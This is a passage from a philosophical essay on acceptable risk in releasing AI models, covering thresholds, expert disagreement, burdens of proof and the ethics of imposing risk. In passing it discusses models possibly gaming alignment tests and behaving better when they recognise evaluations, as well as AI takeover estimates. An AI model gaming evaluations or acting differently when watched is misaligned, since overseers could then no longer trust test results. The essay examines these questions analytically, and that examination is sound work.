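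Nor is 2% an allowance for each new model. Aaronson was pricing one grand bargain, and Häggström's version covers AI development as a whole. If Altman treated 2% as acceptable for GPT-5, Häggström argues, he would presumably do the same for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and other companies could do so for their own models. If each release has a 2% chance of causing extinction, given that humanity has survived the earlier ones, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ. The table shows how this falls and compares it with two smaller risks:

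| Risk per release | Chance of surviving 10 releases | 35 releases | 100 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 49% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| One in a million | 99.999% | 99.997% | 99.99% |

If each release carries a 2% risk of human extinction, humanity is slightly more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases. To keep the total risk down to 2%, each release could carry a risk of at most about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

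The sum assumes that one safe release is no evidence that the next will be safe, which might be false. If the 2% reflects doubt about a single fact, such as whether models built in a certain way are dangerous at all, then several safe releases are evidence that later ones will be safe too, and the total risk stays closer to 2%. But each new model is usually more capable than the last, which could raise the later risks. In either case, a norm about single releases has to divide up some total risk. Facts about harm won't settle whether every company should get an equal share or whether the first to release may use up most of it.

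### What the benefits are worth

*Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, finds no credible way to derive a probability limit and calls it implausible to set one without regard to the benefits. The two sides of the AI debate describe those benefits very differently. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares our situation to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. She has no safe option, because she will probably die soon without surgery. Likewise, about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could prevent most of those deaths.

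His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people alive today have 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. The launch raises life expectancy if

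(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If success would only raise the remaining years from 40 to 60, the same reasoning gives a limit of one third.

Bostrom puts results like these in a table headed "Acceptable AI-risk". But the calculation shows only that a launch would raise the average life expectancy of people now alive. Calling the risk acceptable on those grounds assumes that we should be willing to gamble everything on a higher average, which is another bridging premise. He acknowledges some of what he leaves out, including everyone who might live later, and presents his models as a few ways of looking at a problem too complex for one paper.

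Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), disputes the premise of the calculation, not its arithmetic. He cares about future generations, and he thinks most people want more from the future than a long and pleasant life for themselves. He expects that an average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, and Bostrom's heart patient shows that people do accept large risks when they are already dying. Still, many healthy people in their thirties don't think of themselves as patients, and a life-expectancy calculation can't show that they should.

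The researcher's model is likely to bring much smaller benefits than a cure for ageing. Suppose the drugs it helps chemists find would save 50,000 lives and the catastrophe would kill everyone. At a risk of one in a million, the lives saved would outnumber the 8,000 expected deaths. At one in five, the expected deaths would be 1.6 billion, far more than any list of promising drugs could offset. So the benefits could decide the matter if her most optimistic colleagues are right about *p*, but they hardly count if the most pessimistic are.

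### Whose risk it is, and who must refrain

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), who study the ethical risks of AI, distinguish between the people who decide about a risk, those who benefit from it and those exposed to it. The heart patient is all three, since she decides about her own life and benefits if the operation works. In an AI release these are mostly different people, and the values of *p* and *H* don't show this. Douglas and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act defines risk by probability and severity alone.

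Hansson describes a gas leak in the machine room of a chemical factory. The manager can either send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 people living nearby a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Releasing the gas leads to ten expected deaths, and sending in the repairman leads to 0.9. Yet Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put nearly all the danger on one person. Under Hansson's criterion, everyone has a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk, which is overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

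How much risk seems acceptable also depends on who decides. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* treats the launch of a superintelligent system as a bet and finds that humanity could rationally accept risks of a few per cent. But selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks. An elderly billionaire who runs a company might reasonably want to launch at odds that would be very bad for a healthy child.

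The conclusion that nobody should deploy a system also leaves open who has to do what. The researcher, her chief executive, the company's customers and the government all face the same *p* and *H*. If the release would be terrible, perhaps lawmakers should forbid it, or perhaps every employee should refuse to work on it. Häggström calls for strict regulation, first in the United States and then by international agreement, because he doubts that the companies will stop when asked. Someone could agree with him and still think that employees may do their jobs until the law changes. And if the researcher's employer would give the decision to someone else, her refusal might not lower *p*. A norm for AI researchers therefore needs a premise about why researchers, in particular, have to refrain.

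### Value judgements in "safe" and "risk"

People seldom state the argument's first line in the seemingly factual terms used earlier. They say that a model is safe, or that the risk is low, and "safe" and "low" already contain value judgements.

Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic argument that doing science requires value judgments. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

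Let *q* be the probability, after all the tests, that a model is dangerous. Let *L* be the loss from wrongly calling it safe, and *B* the benefits lost by wrongly calling it dangerous. If we want to minimize the expected loss, we should call the model safe only when *qL* is less than (1 − *q*)*B*, or equivalently when *q* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*). This threshold is a half if the two mistakes are equally bad, and one in a thousand if wrongly calling the model safe is 999 times worse. Two testers with the same evidence and the same *q* can therefore disagree about whether the model is safe because one of them cares more about the lost benefits.

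Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction. According to Häggström, three physicists investigated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but their report, dated 1946, still called further work on the subject "highly desirable". The test had gone ahead in July 1945. Häggström finds the same pattern in OpenAI's release of GPT-4. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that further research was needed. In both cases somebody decided that "probably not" was good enough, and that decision didn't follow from the physics or the test results alone.

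Some critics of Rudner say that scientists should only report probabilities and let others decide what to accept. He answered that to report a probability of *p* is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, which raises the same problem. This is not very convincing, because a colleague who says "one in five" may just be expressing how confident she is, without having accepted any further hypothesis. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), agrees that Rudner's critics had a point, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, arguing that in practice they can't avoid value judgements. The researcher's colleagues have done roughly what Rudner's critics recommend by giving her numbers, but she still has to decide which numbers are low enough.

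AI companies often want a category instead of a number. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The highest of a model's four ratings determined whether OpenAI could deploy it. Somebody had to choose the cut-offs and decide to use the highest rating. Under that rule, a model rated medium in all four areas gets the same result as a model rated medium in one and low in the rest.

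Hansson thinks it is dangerous to let practical stakes decide what counts as scientific knowledge, since people need a common stock of results that they can use for many purposes. But he thinks people may need to act on a possible danger with much weaker evidence than a textbook would require. He imagines checking a revolver, finding it empty and saying that he knows it isn't loaded. If somebody then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably say no, because much more now depends on the same evidence.

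This matters when a company reports that its tests found nothing wrong. If testers run 10,000 independent trials without a catastrophic failure, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about three in 10,000, which is 300 times one in a million. Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy. Aaronson leaned the other way in 2023. Since ChatGPT had killed nobody as far as he knew, he suggested that curiosity should outweigh fear until the harm reached at least some tiny fraction of what we accept from cars and power saws. They disagree about who should bear the burden of uncertainty, and no test of the model could show which of them is right.

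"Risk" also involves a value judgement. Hansson explains that in professional risk analysis, it usually means the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of how bad the event would be. Somebody has to decide what is unwanted before anyone can measure the risk. That decision is easy for mass death, but if a model did the work of a million clerks, some people would count this as a harm and others as the main benefit.

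### What risk claims do establish

The deployment norm still depends on claims about risk. It forbids putting others at serious risk, so it applies only once someone has given evidence of such a risk. A researcher who blocks a harmless model because she dislikes her employer isn't following the norm.

Facts about risk can also settle some choices without any argument about values. If two ways of releasing the model have the same benefits and expose the same people, but one has a smaller chance of catastrophe, nobody has a good reason to prefer the other. The researcher doesn't need a threshold for acceptable risk to decide that case, or cases where the risk is 10⁻³⁰ or disaster is nearly certain.

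Most releases are not like this. Suppose again that the catastrophe would kill everyone and that the model would otherwise save 50,000 lives. Different bridging premises then lead to different verdicts on the same facts:

| Bridging premise | *p* = one in a million | *p* = 1% | *p* = one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never impose a risk of extinction above one in 10 million | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
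| Release if the expected lives saved exceed the expected lives lost | Release | Refuse | Refuse |
| Accept a risk of up to 2% for a very useful model | Release | Release | Refuse |

The researcher could find out which column she is in with better evidence about *p*, but to choose a row she needs a moral reason for preferring one premise to the others.

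## What a norm can require when experts disagree about the risk

Suppose the researcher and her colleagues all accept the deployment norm and agree on an acceptable-risk threshold of 2%, the figure Aaronson gave for his own bargain. Two colleagues can still sincerely follow the norm and disagree about what it requires, because they estimate the risk of this release differently. One who puts it at one in five thinks she must refuse, while one who puts it at one in a million thinks the norm doesn't apply to this model, much as a rule against unsafe bridges doesn't apply to a safe one.

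A norm that rests on a claim about a model's risk seems to bind only the people who accept that claim. They would probably have held the model back anyway, and the people who most need restraining are those who think it is safe.

### Whether the norm should follow the actor's beliefs

A 2026 forum post, *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, defends this result. It responds to Scott Alexander's essay on "deontological bars", moral prohibitions that apply even when breaking them would have better results. Some people think such a bar forbids supporting the companies racing to build extremely powerful AI.

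The poster points out that few people would see a bar on supporting a company that used AI to help puppies. The alleged bar presupposes that a company has a reasonable chance of causing something like human extinction. Deontological ethics often judges people by their intentions, so the poster concludes that an employee breaks the bar only if she herself believes the company is likely to cause great harm. She doesn't have to believe that her work is forbidden. The poster argues that without the condition about her beliefs, the bar would be consequentialism in disguise. Critics whose real complaint is that an employee has misjudged the danger should say so instead of accusing her of breaking a rule.

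One commenter replied that rules exist to override people's conclusions about particular cases. A rule can coordinate people with different beliefs only if it also applies to those who think it is wrong in this case. Another commenter thought "thou shalt not kill" helps a community because it is short and clear, and would lose this value if it made exceptions for killers with good reasons.

The poster answered with the example of a rule that house guests must not intentionally destroy the host's things. The rule applies to every guest, but only a guest who smashes a glass on purpose breaks the rule, not one who drops a glass by accident. As for killing, everyone who drives imposes a small risk of death on others, and hardly anyone treats driving as forbidden. The poster inferred that the real prohibition is on murder, which requires intent.

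The two positions are partly compatible. The rule "refuse if you put the risk above 2%" refers to the actor's beliefs, as the poster wants, and it also binds some people who think it mistaken in the case at hand, such as a researcher who puts the risk at 5% but thinks the medical benefits are worth it. But it can't bind the colleague who puts the risk at one in a million. To bind him, a rule needs a trigger that doesn't depend on his own estimate. The engineers' code has one, since an engineer may not sign plans that fail the applicable standard even if he is sure the structure will stand. An AI company could similarly require its staff to hold a model back whenever two of five evaluators put the risk above 2%.

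The poster's examples are also unusually favourable to the poster's view. People who expose others to danger usually don't intend harm, unlike someone who smashes a glass on purpose. If a guest juggles the host's glasses, sincerely sure that he won't drop one, the host can fairly object before any glass breaks, even though the guest doesn't mean to break anything. We don't permit all driving either, and a drunk driver can't defend himself by saying that he felt fine.

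A belief-relative norm, under which a person's obligations depend on what she believes about the risk, also rewards ignorance. The researcher could keep her estimate low by not running a test that might raise it. Her company could comply by giving every release decision to its most optimistic employee.

### Facts, beliefs and evidence

In *On What Matters* (2011), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished three senses in which an act can be wrong. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it is wrong given all the morally relevant facts, including those nobody knows. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong assuming the person's beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong assuming the truth of the beliefs that the available evidence gives her decisive reason to hold.

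A case Frank Jackson published in 1991 shows why the differences matter. A doctor is treating a patient for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug A will relieve it but not cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which.

To put illustrative numbers on this, let a complete cure be worth 100, partial relief 80 and death −10,000. Drug A is then worth 80, while either of the others is worth

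0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−10,000) = −4,950.

Any sensible doctor would prescribe A, even though she knows it isn't the best drug. In the fact-relative sense, she ought to prescribe whichever of B and C is the cure, but she could pick the cure only by luck, and it would be reckless to try.

Suppose a dream has convinced the doctor that drug B is the cure. She ought to prescribe B in the belief-relative sense, and also in the fact-relative sense if B happens to be the cure. Her patient would still have good reason to be appalled. Only the evidence-relative sense requires her to prescribe A.

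A fact-relative deployment norm would forbid releasing a model that will in fact cause a catastrophe. A researcher can't tell whether she would be complying with it, and it would excuse a company that took a one-in-five chance of catastrophe and got lucky. An evidence-relative norm avoids both problems because it depends on what the available evidence supports, whatever the person believes. The poster's view is more plausible as an account of blame. We may well blame an honest optimist less than a colleague who expected the disaster, and still think neither should have approved the release.

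### What a reasonable practitioner would have believed

English courts made a similar choice about negligence in *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837). Menlove had built a hayrick near the edge of his land. When people warned him that it might catch fire, he said he would chance it. The rick caught fire, and the flames destroyed Vaughan's cottages. Menlove's lawyers argued that he had honestly followed his own best judgement and shouldn't have to pay for lacking the highest intelligence. The court instead held him to the caution of a man of ordinary prudence.

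Courts judge professionals by what a reasonable member of the profession would have believed and done. This standard is harder to apply when members of the profession disagree. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient had suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctor gave without a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether to use relaxants. The judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, even if other doctors reject it. The jury found for the hospital.

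By that test, the researcher could release the model if a responsible body of AI researchers thought the risk was tiny. But in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that the experts' opinion must have a logical basis. Her optimistic colleague would then have to explain why he puts the risk at one in a million rather than one in a thousand. Common practice is not always a defence either. In 1932 a US appeals court found the owners of two tugs liable for not fitting radios that would have warned of a storm. Few tug owners supplied them, but the court reasoned that a whole trade can be too slow to take precautions.

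Negligence law is a better model for the deployment norm than the forum post's, but the timing is very different. People usually sue for negligence after the harm has happened, while colleagues have to judge whether an estimate of catastrophic risk is reasonable before anyone knows who was right.

### What AI researchers believe

The newest large survey with published results, from 2023, asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered, with a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey used four similar questions. The median answer was 5% for three of them and 10%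 for the fourth, so the wording seems to have made little difference to the typical answer. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 it still listed the results as coming soon.

The question has no deadline and covers AI as a whole, so none of these figures is an estimate for a single release. They do show that estimates of 1% and 50% for the overall risk are both well within the range of opinion in the field, so a norm that let researchers rely on any estimate their colleagues consider normal would forbid almost nothing.

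Perhaps estimates from people who have studied AI safety deserve more weight. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the central concepts of AI safety. But people who were already worried are more likely to take up AI safety, so agreement among those who study it is weaker evidence than it looks.

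The disagreement has continued as AI has advanced. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how safety researchers' warnings became far more urgent that autumn, while many of their premises remained contested. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* calls for less attention to seemingly precise probabilities and more to the pathways to disaster. Its two writers say they are not AI experts, but they are right that a number is hard to check without the reasoning behind it. Still, a researcher who releases the model without giving a number is treating the risk as low enough.

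She can't resolve the disagreement by asking an AI either. Kauk asked 241 language models the survey question, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers probably reflect what people have written, including earlier surveys, so they amount to far fewer than 241 independent opinions.

### Whose evidence counts

People outside an AI company usually lack much of the evidence available inside it. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company's previous rating was "very low".

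METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of this assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

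So an outsider who read only the public report could reasonably have been more confident in the monitoring than METR was. The reviewers also had limited access, since they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review, although it redacted nothing and they didn't change their conclusions.

METR got much more access for its next project. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other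 AI developers.

An evidence-relative norm has to specify whose evidence counts. A researcher should be judged by the evidence she has and any she could get with reasonable effort. Otherwise, she could benefit from not looking. But researchers at other companies can hold her to the norm only if they can see roughly the same evidence. Some secrecy is justified because publishing the details might be dangerous, and in those cases the best substitute is an outside reviewer with full access.

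### Combining the estimates

The researcher still has several estimates and must make one decision. Suppose three equally well-informed colleagues put the risk at 0.0001% (one in a million), 1% and 20%. The mean is 7%, the median is 1%, and the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is about 0.13%. With a threshold of 2%, she should refuse to release if she uses the mean, but may release if she uses the median or the geometric mean.

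The methods also react differently when one colleague takes a more extreme view:

| Method | Original estimates | Optimist says one in a billion | Pessimist says 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7% | 7% | 30% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean | 0.13% | 0.013% | 0.21% |

If she thinks each colleague is equally likely to have the right probability, the rules of probability imply that she should use the mean. The mean gives pessimists a lot of power, since any one of the three can push it over 2% by saying more than 6%. The geometric mean gives similar power to optimists, since a single answer of zero makes it zero, and some of the researchers in the 2023 survey did answer zero. The median is the hardest for one person to manipulate, but it ignores how worried the most worried colleague is, which seems strange when the harm is a catastrophe.

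The mean of colleagues' risk estimates seems the best starting point for a decision about catastrophe, provided that the researcher first asks each colleague for reasons and gives less weight to anyone who has none. She should also choose how to combine the estimates before she sees them, so that she can't pick the method that gives the answer she wants.

The researcher's colleagues may disagree about the threshold as well as the risk, but averaging their moral views is harder to justify than averaging their risk estimates. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) considers a proposal to score each option under each moral theory and weight the scores by one's confidence in the theories. In an invented pandemic example, a full lockdown gets the highest total, 31 against 26 for each alternative, although two of the three theories rank it last. Van de Poel objects that scores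 from different theories may not be comparable, and that officials couldn't justify the result to the public by giving moral reasons for it. The second objection applies to the researcher too. She can tell people that her best estimate of the risk was 7%, but a weighted average of moral theories would poorly explain why she exposed them to it.

### When several companies decide separately

Even a careful estimate can be wrong, and a mistaken release becomes more likely when several AI labs can each release a similar system. Suppose five labs have developed the same dangerous capability, and each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging its release as safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one lab releases the system.

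Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When each of several well-meaning people can act alone, whether anyone acts depends on the most optimistic one, who is more likely than the others to have made a mistake. All five labs could follow a belief-relative norm perfectly, with no greed or carelessness, and at least one would still release the system two times in five. To lower the overall chance to 10%, each lab would have to cut its error rate to about 2%.

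The three philosophers propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should be less ready to act alone. If the labs released the system only when at least three of the five judged it safe, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 41% to just under 1%. An outvoted lab also has a reason to doubt its own judgment. Suppose the system was initially as likely to be harmful as safe, and each lab has a 10% chance of error in either direction. If four labs judge it harmful and one judges it safe, the odds are 729 to 1 that it is harmful.

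These figures assume that the labs make mistakes independently. Labs that use the same tests may all miss the same fault, and if their mistakes always coincided, the chance of a harmful release would be 10% with or without a vote. Giving every lab a veto, however, can block beneficial releases. If each of the five labs had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a beneficial model harmful, at least one would block it 41% of the time. This is a reason to defer to the group's judgement rather than always to the most worried person, except where a wrong release would be much worse than a wrong refusal.

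This is good support for the commenter's view that a rule must bind people who disagree with it. An outvoted lab will usually think the rule is mistaken this time. If labs may ignore the vote whenever they think so, the chance of a harmful release goes back up to 41%.

### Who has to prove what

Häggström proposes that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy. Unresolved disagreement would then be a reason to wait. The optimist would have to persuade the others, and the researcher wouldn't have to prove the pessimist right. This seems fair, since developers choose to create the risk, expect to profit from it and hold most of the evidence. The proposal also has precedents. After a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people in the United States, a 1938 law required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

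The proposal needs a standard of proof as well as a threshold. Suppose a company is 60% confident that the risk of a release is one in a million and 40% confident that it is 20%. It could truthfully say that the risk is more likely than not to be below 2%. Yet the overall probability of catastrophe is about 8% (40% of 20%). The company should have to show that this overall figure is below the threshold, after allowing for the chance that its analysis is wrong.

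Critics can object that nobody could meet such a burden. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, finds no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the tests. More testing alone won't resolve this, because ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure under realistic conditions. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its own assessment, that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. If models behave better when they recognise a test, even 3 million good results would be weak evidence of how they behave outside tests.

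The case for making developers prove that a system is safe, even if nobody can do so, is persuasive for systems that could plausibly kill a very large number of people. We wouldn't open a bridge to the public if its engineer couldn't work out what load it would bear. But applying this requirement to every model would amount to a ban, and would block harmless models along with dangerous ones. People who favour a ban should defend it openly, including the loss of drugs that chemists would otherwise have found with the help of these models.

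In practice, developers can sometimes meet this burden. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims, and Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because of evidence of limited capability. Reviewers can also tell when a developer hasn't made its case. Earlier in 2026, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise it.

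The argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous becomes less convincing as models improve. Once it no longer holds, a developer has to show that its alignment training and safeguards work, and the October reviewers found the evidence for that inadequate. A burden-of-proof norm would then require developers to wait for better methods. The delay could last years and lead to deaths, but the norm would also give companies a strong reason to pay for research into those methods.

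The researcher can apply this before her deadline by asking her most optimistic colleague why he thinks the risk is low. If he thinks the model lacks the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe, she can ask people outside the team to check. If he is relying on its good behaviour in tests, he hasn't justified a figure anywhere near one in a million, and under this norm she should refuse.

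## Why exposing people to a risk can wrong them

Suppose the researcher approves the release even though her most optimistic colleague can't justify his estimate. Ten years later, the model has helped chemists develop several good drugs and nobody has died because of it. It isn't obvious that anyone has a complaint against her.

The deployment norm implies that exposing people to a serious risk can wrong them even if no harm follows, because it forbids putting people at serious risk as well as harming them. Philosophers call exposing others to a chance of harm "risk imposition". Following Judith Jarvis Thomson, they call a risk "pure" if the harm never happens. If pure risks wrong nobody, the norm could still help prevent deaths, but a company that risked the public's lives without harming anyone would have nothing to apologise for.

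### Whether a harmless risk wrongs anyone

Philosophers often discuss a case in which a friend plays Russian roulette on you while you sleep. The gun doesn't fire and you never find out. Most people think he has still wronged you, and fear can't be the reason, because you felt none.

A sceptic would say that only the resulting harm matters, so you have nothing to complain about. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) summarises an argument by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry that supports the sceptic. Suppose a quarter of the men who breathe a certain dose of a toxin at work fall seriously ill, but the toxin affects only men with a particular trait. A man without the trait was never going to fall ill, so saying that he runs a 25% risk reflects our ignorance about him. Similarly, the researcher's model either has a fault that will lead to catastrophe or it doesn't. If it doesn't, nobody lost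 anything from the danger that one colleague put at one in five.

Perry concludes only that risks aren't harms, and he thinks that imposing them can still infringe people's rights. A thorough sceptic would also judge people's duties by the facts as they turn out, a view that Kenneth Simons, writing in the legal review journal Jotwell, attributes to Thomson. On that view, your friend broke no duty to you, because the gun was never going to fire. The sceptic can still condemn your friend's character and advise the researcher to go by the evidence, since she has nothing else to go by. But the sceptic has to deny that you in particular have a claim against your friend. That seems wrong, because if you found out years later, you would expect him to apologise to you, and it would be a poor answer for him to say that you came to no harm.

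It is harder to explain how exposing someone to a risk can wrong that person. In *Imposing Risk* (2017), which Simons reviews, the legal philosopher John Oberdiek thinks that risks take away safe options. Someone who lays a trap on a path removes your option of walking there safely, even if you never go that way. Likewise, a drunk driver weaving through traffic makes it dangerous for a nearby driver to change lanes, whether or not she has noticed him.

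Simons objects to Oberdiek's account with the case of a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could cause fatal bleeding at any time, but nothing the patient chooses to do will make this more likely. The surgeon hasn't made any of the patient's options less safe than the others, yet has plainly imposed a serious risk. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would be like the sponge, since nobody could avoid it by staying at home. Oberdiek's account therefore explains what is wrong with drunk driving better than it explains what is wrong with releasing a dangerous AI system.

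Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, argues that exposing people to some risks both wrongs and harms them. Someone who tries to injure you denies your moral status, and this sets back your interest in dignity even if the attempt fails. But the argument covers only risks imposed without consent and with the aim of causing harm. Placani sets aside the case of Martin, who puts obstacles on a drag race course to make the race more exciting and would be devastated if anyone got hurt. The AI researcher has even less in common with an attacker than Martin does, because she doesn't want the danger at all. So the argument doesn't apply to her, though it could show that a terrorist who releases a dangerous model harms even the people who survive.

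In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained that nobody had asked "if we wanted to be part of their beta test". In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) argue that the residents were dominated, meaning they lived at the mercy of someone with unchecked power. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still dominated, because the master could change his mind. An AI company that may release a model whenever it thinks best has similar power over everyone, even if it uses that power carefully.

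The domination account fits AI well, and it explains why a good outcome doesn't remove the complaint. But the complaint depends on the lack of checks, not on the size of the risk. It would apply to an unregulated release with a one-in-a-billion risk, and might disappear if a well-run regulator approved a release with a one-in-five risk. The people exposed to the second release surely have more to complain about, so domination can be only part of why exposing people to a risk wrongs them.

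Rahul Kumar, whom Maheshwari and Nyholm also discuss, gives a simpler explanation. The drunk driver wrongs you because he risks your life without justification, when you were entitled to expect drivers to keep the risk within acceptable limits. This explanation covers the friend with the gun and could also cover the researcher, because it doesn't require anyone to intend harm or lose an option. It leaves open what the acceptable limits are.

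### Why the right cannot be absolute

A careful driver slightly endangers every pedestrian she passes, and someone who lights a gas stove slightly endangers the neighbours. As Steigleder points out, an unqualified right against risk would drastically restrict what anyone could do. Yet a right not to be harmed seems to imply a right not to be exposed to a risk of harm. Robert Nozick raised the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asking how slight a probability of harm could violate someone's rights, and Thomson took it up in *The Realm of Rights* (1990).

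Nozick saw a difficulty with the obvious repair, which is to say that a risk violates rights only if its expected harm exceeds some threshold. Suppose we value a life at $10 million, and a driver exposes a pedestrian to a one-in-100-million chance of death. The expected loss is ten cents. If that is too little to violate the pedestrian's rights, it seems that a thief may take ten cents from the pedestrian's pocket. Yet we normally think that theft violates rights however little the thief takes.

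Steigleder avoids this by giving everyone both a right not to be exposed to relevant risks without sufficient reason and a right, within limits, to do things that impose risks on others. A ban on driving or cooking would take away a great deal of freedom, whereas a ban on stealing small coins takes away none that anyone was entitled to. This is a good reason to treat small risks differently from small thefts, but it leaves open how small the risks must be.

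*Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) proposes to rethink risk instead of rights, and to consider how normal a harm would be as well as how probable. If a careful driver kills somebody, we look for a special explanation, such as a burst tyre, but we don't need one for a death in a game of Russian roulette. This test distinguishes driving from roulette without setting a numerical limit on probability. The test is harder to apply to a new AI model, because nobody has enough experience of such models to know what is normal for them.

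Thresholds for single acts also allow small risks to add up over many releases. James (2015) suggests in *The Distinctive Significance of Systemic Risk* that imposing risk systematically can be unjust even if harm never follows and nobody in particular is to blame. He proposes responsibilities of "Collective Due Care", which call for a precautionary attitude in public decisions. These would give AI companies and governments a reason to limit the total risk, but an individual researcher can't fulfill them alone.

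Hansson's solution is to permit risks that are part of a fair exchange. Drivers endanger one another, but each gains from being allowed to drive, so a system of road traffic can work to everyone's advantage. Some people get little in return, however, such as Amish farmers who reject modern transport. Oberdiek replies that even they benefit from a general permission to do things with a similar balance of risks and benefits. Simons finds this promising but wonders whether it again requires adding up gains across people, which Oberdiek wanted to avoid. In AI the exchange is more one-sided. A subsistence farmer who never uses the model can't expose the company's staff to a comparable risk, so the release would have to benefit him in some other way, such as through cheaper medicines.

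Compensation might make up for an unequal exchange. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, considers Jeb, one of ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of being hit by falling aircraft parts over a lifetime, and Jeb loses an arm. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate for the injury. The airlines could promise this sum to each victim, or they could pay all ten million people 50 cents in advance. Either scheme would cost an expected $5 million. But under the second, it would be callous to point out to Jeb that he had already received his 50 cents.

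Compensating people in full doesn't always justify exposing them to a risk. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets people point a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs, pull the trigger once, and pay for any damage. Nobody should accept that rule, however generous the payments. No payment can compensate someone for being killed, and if an AI model killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

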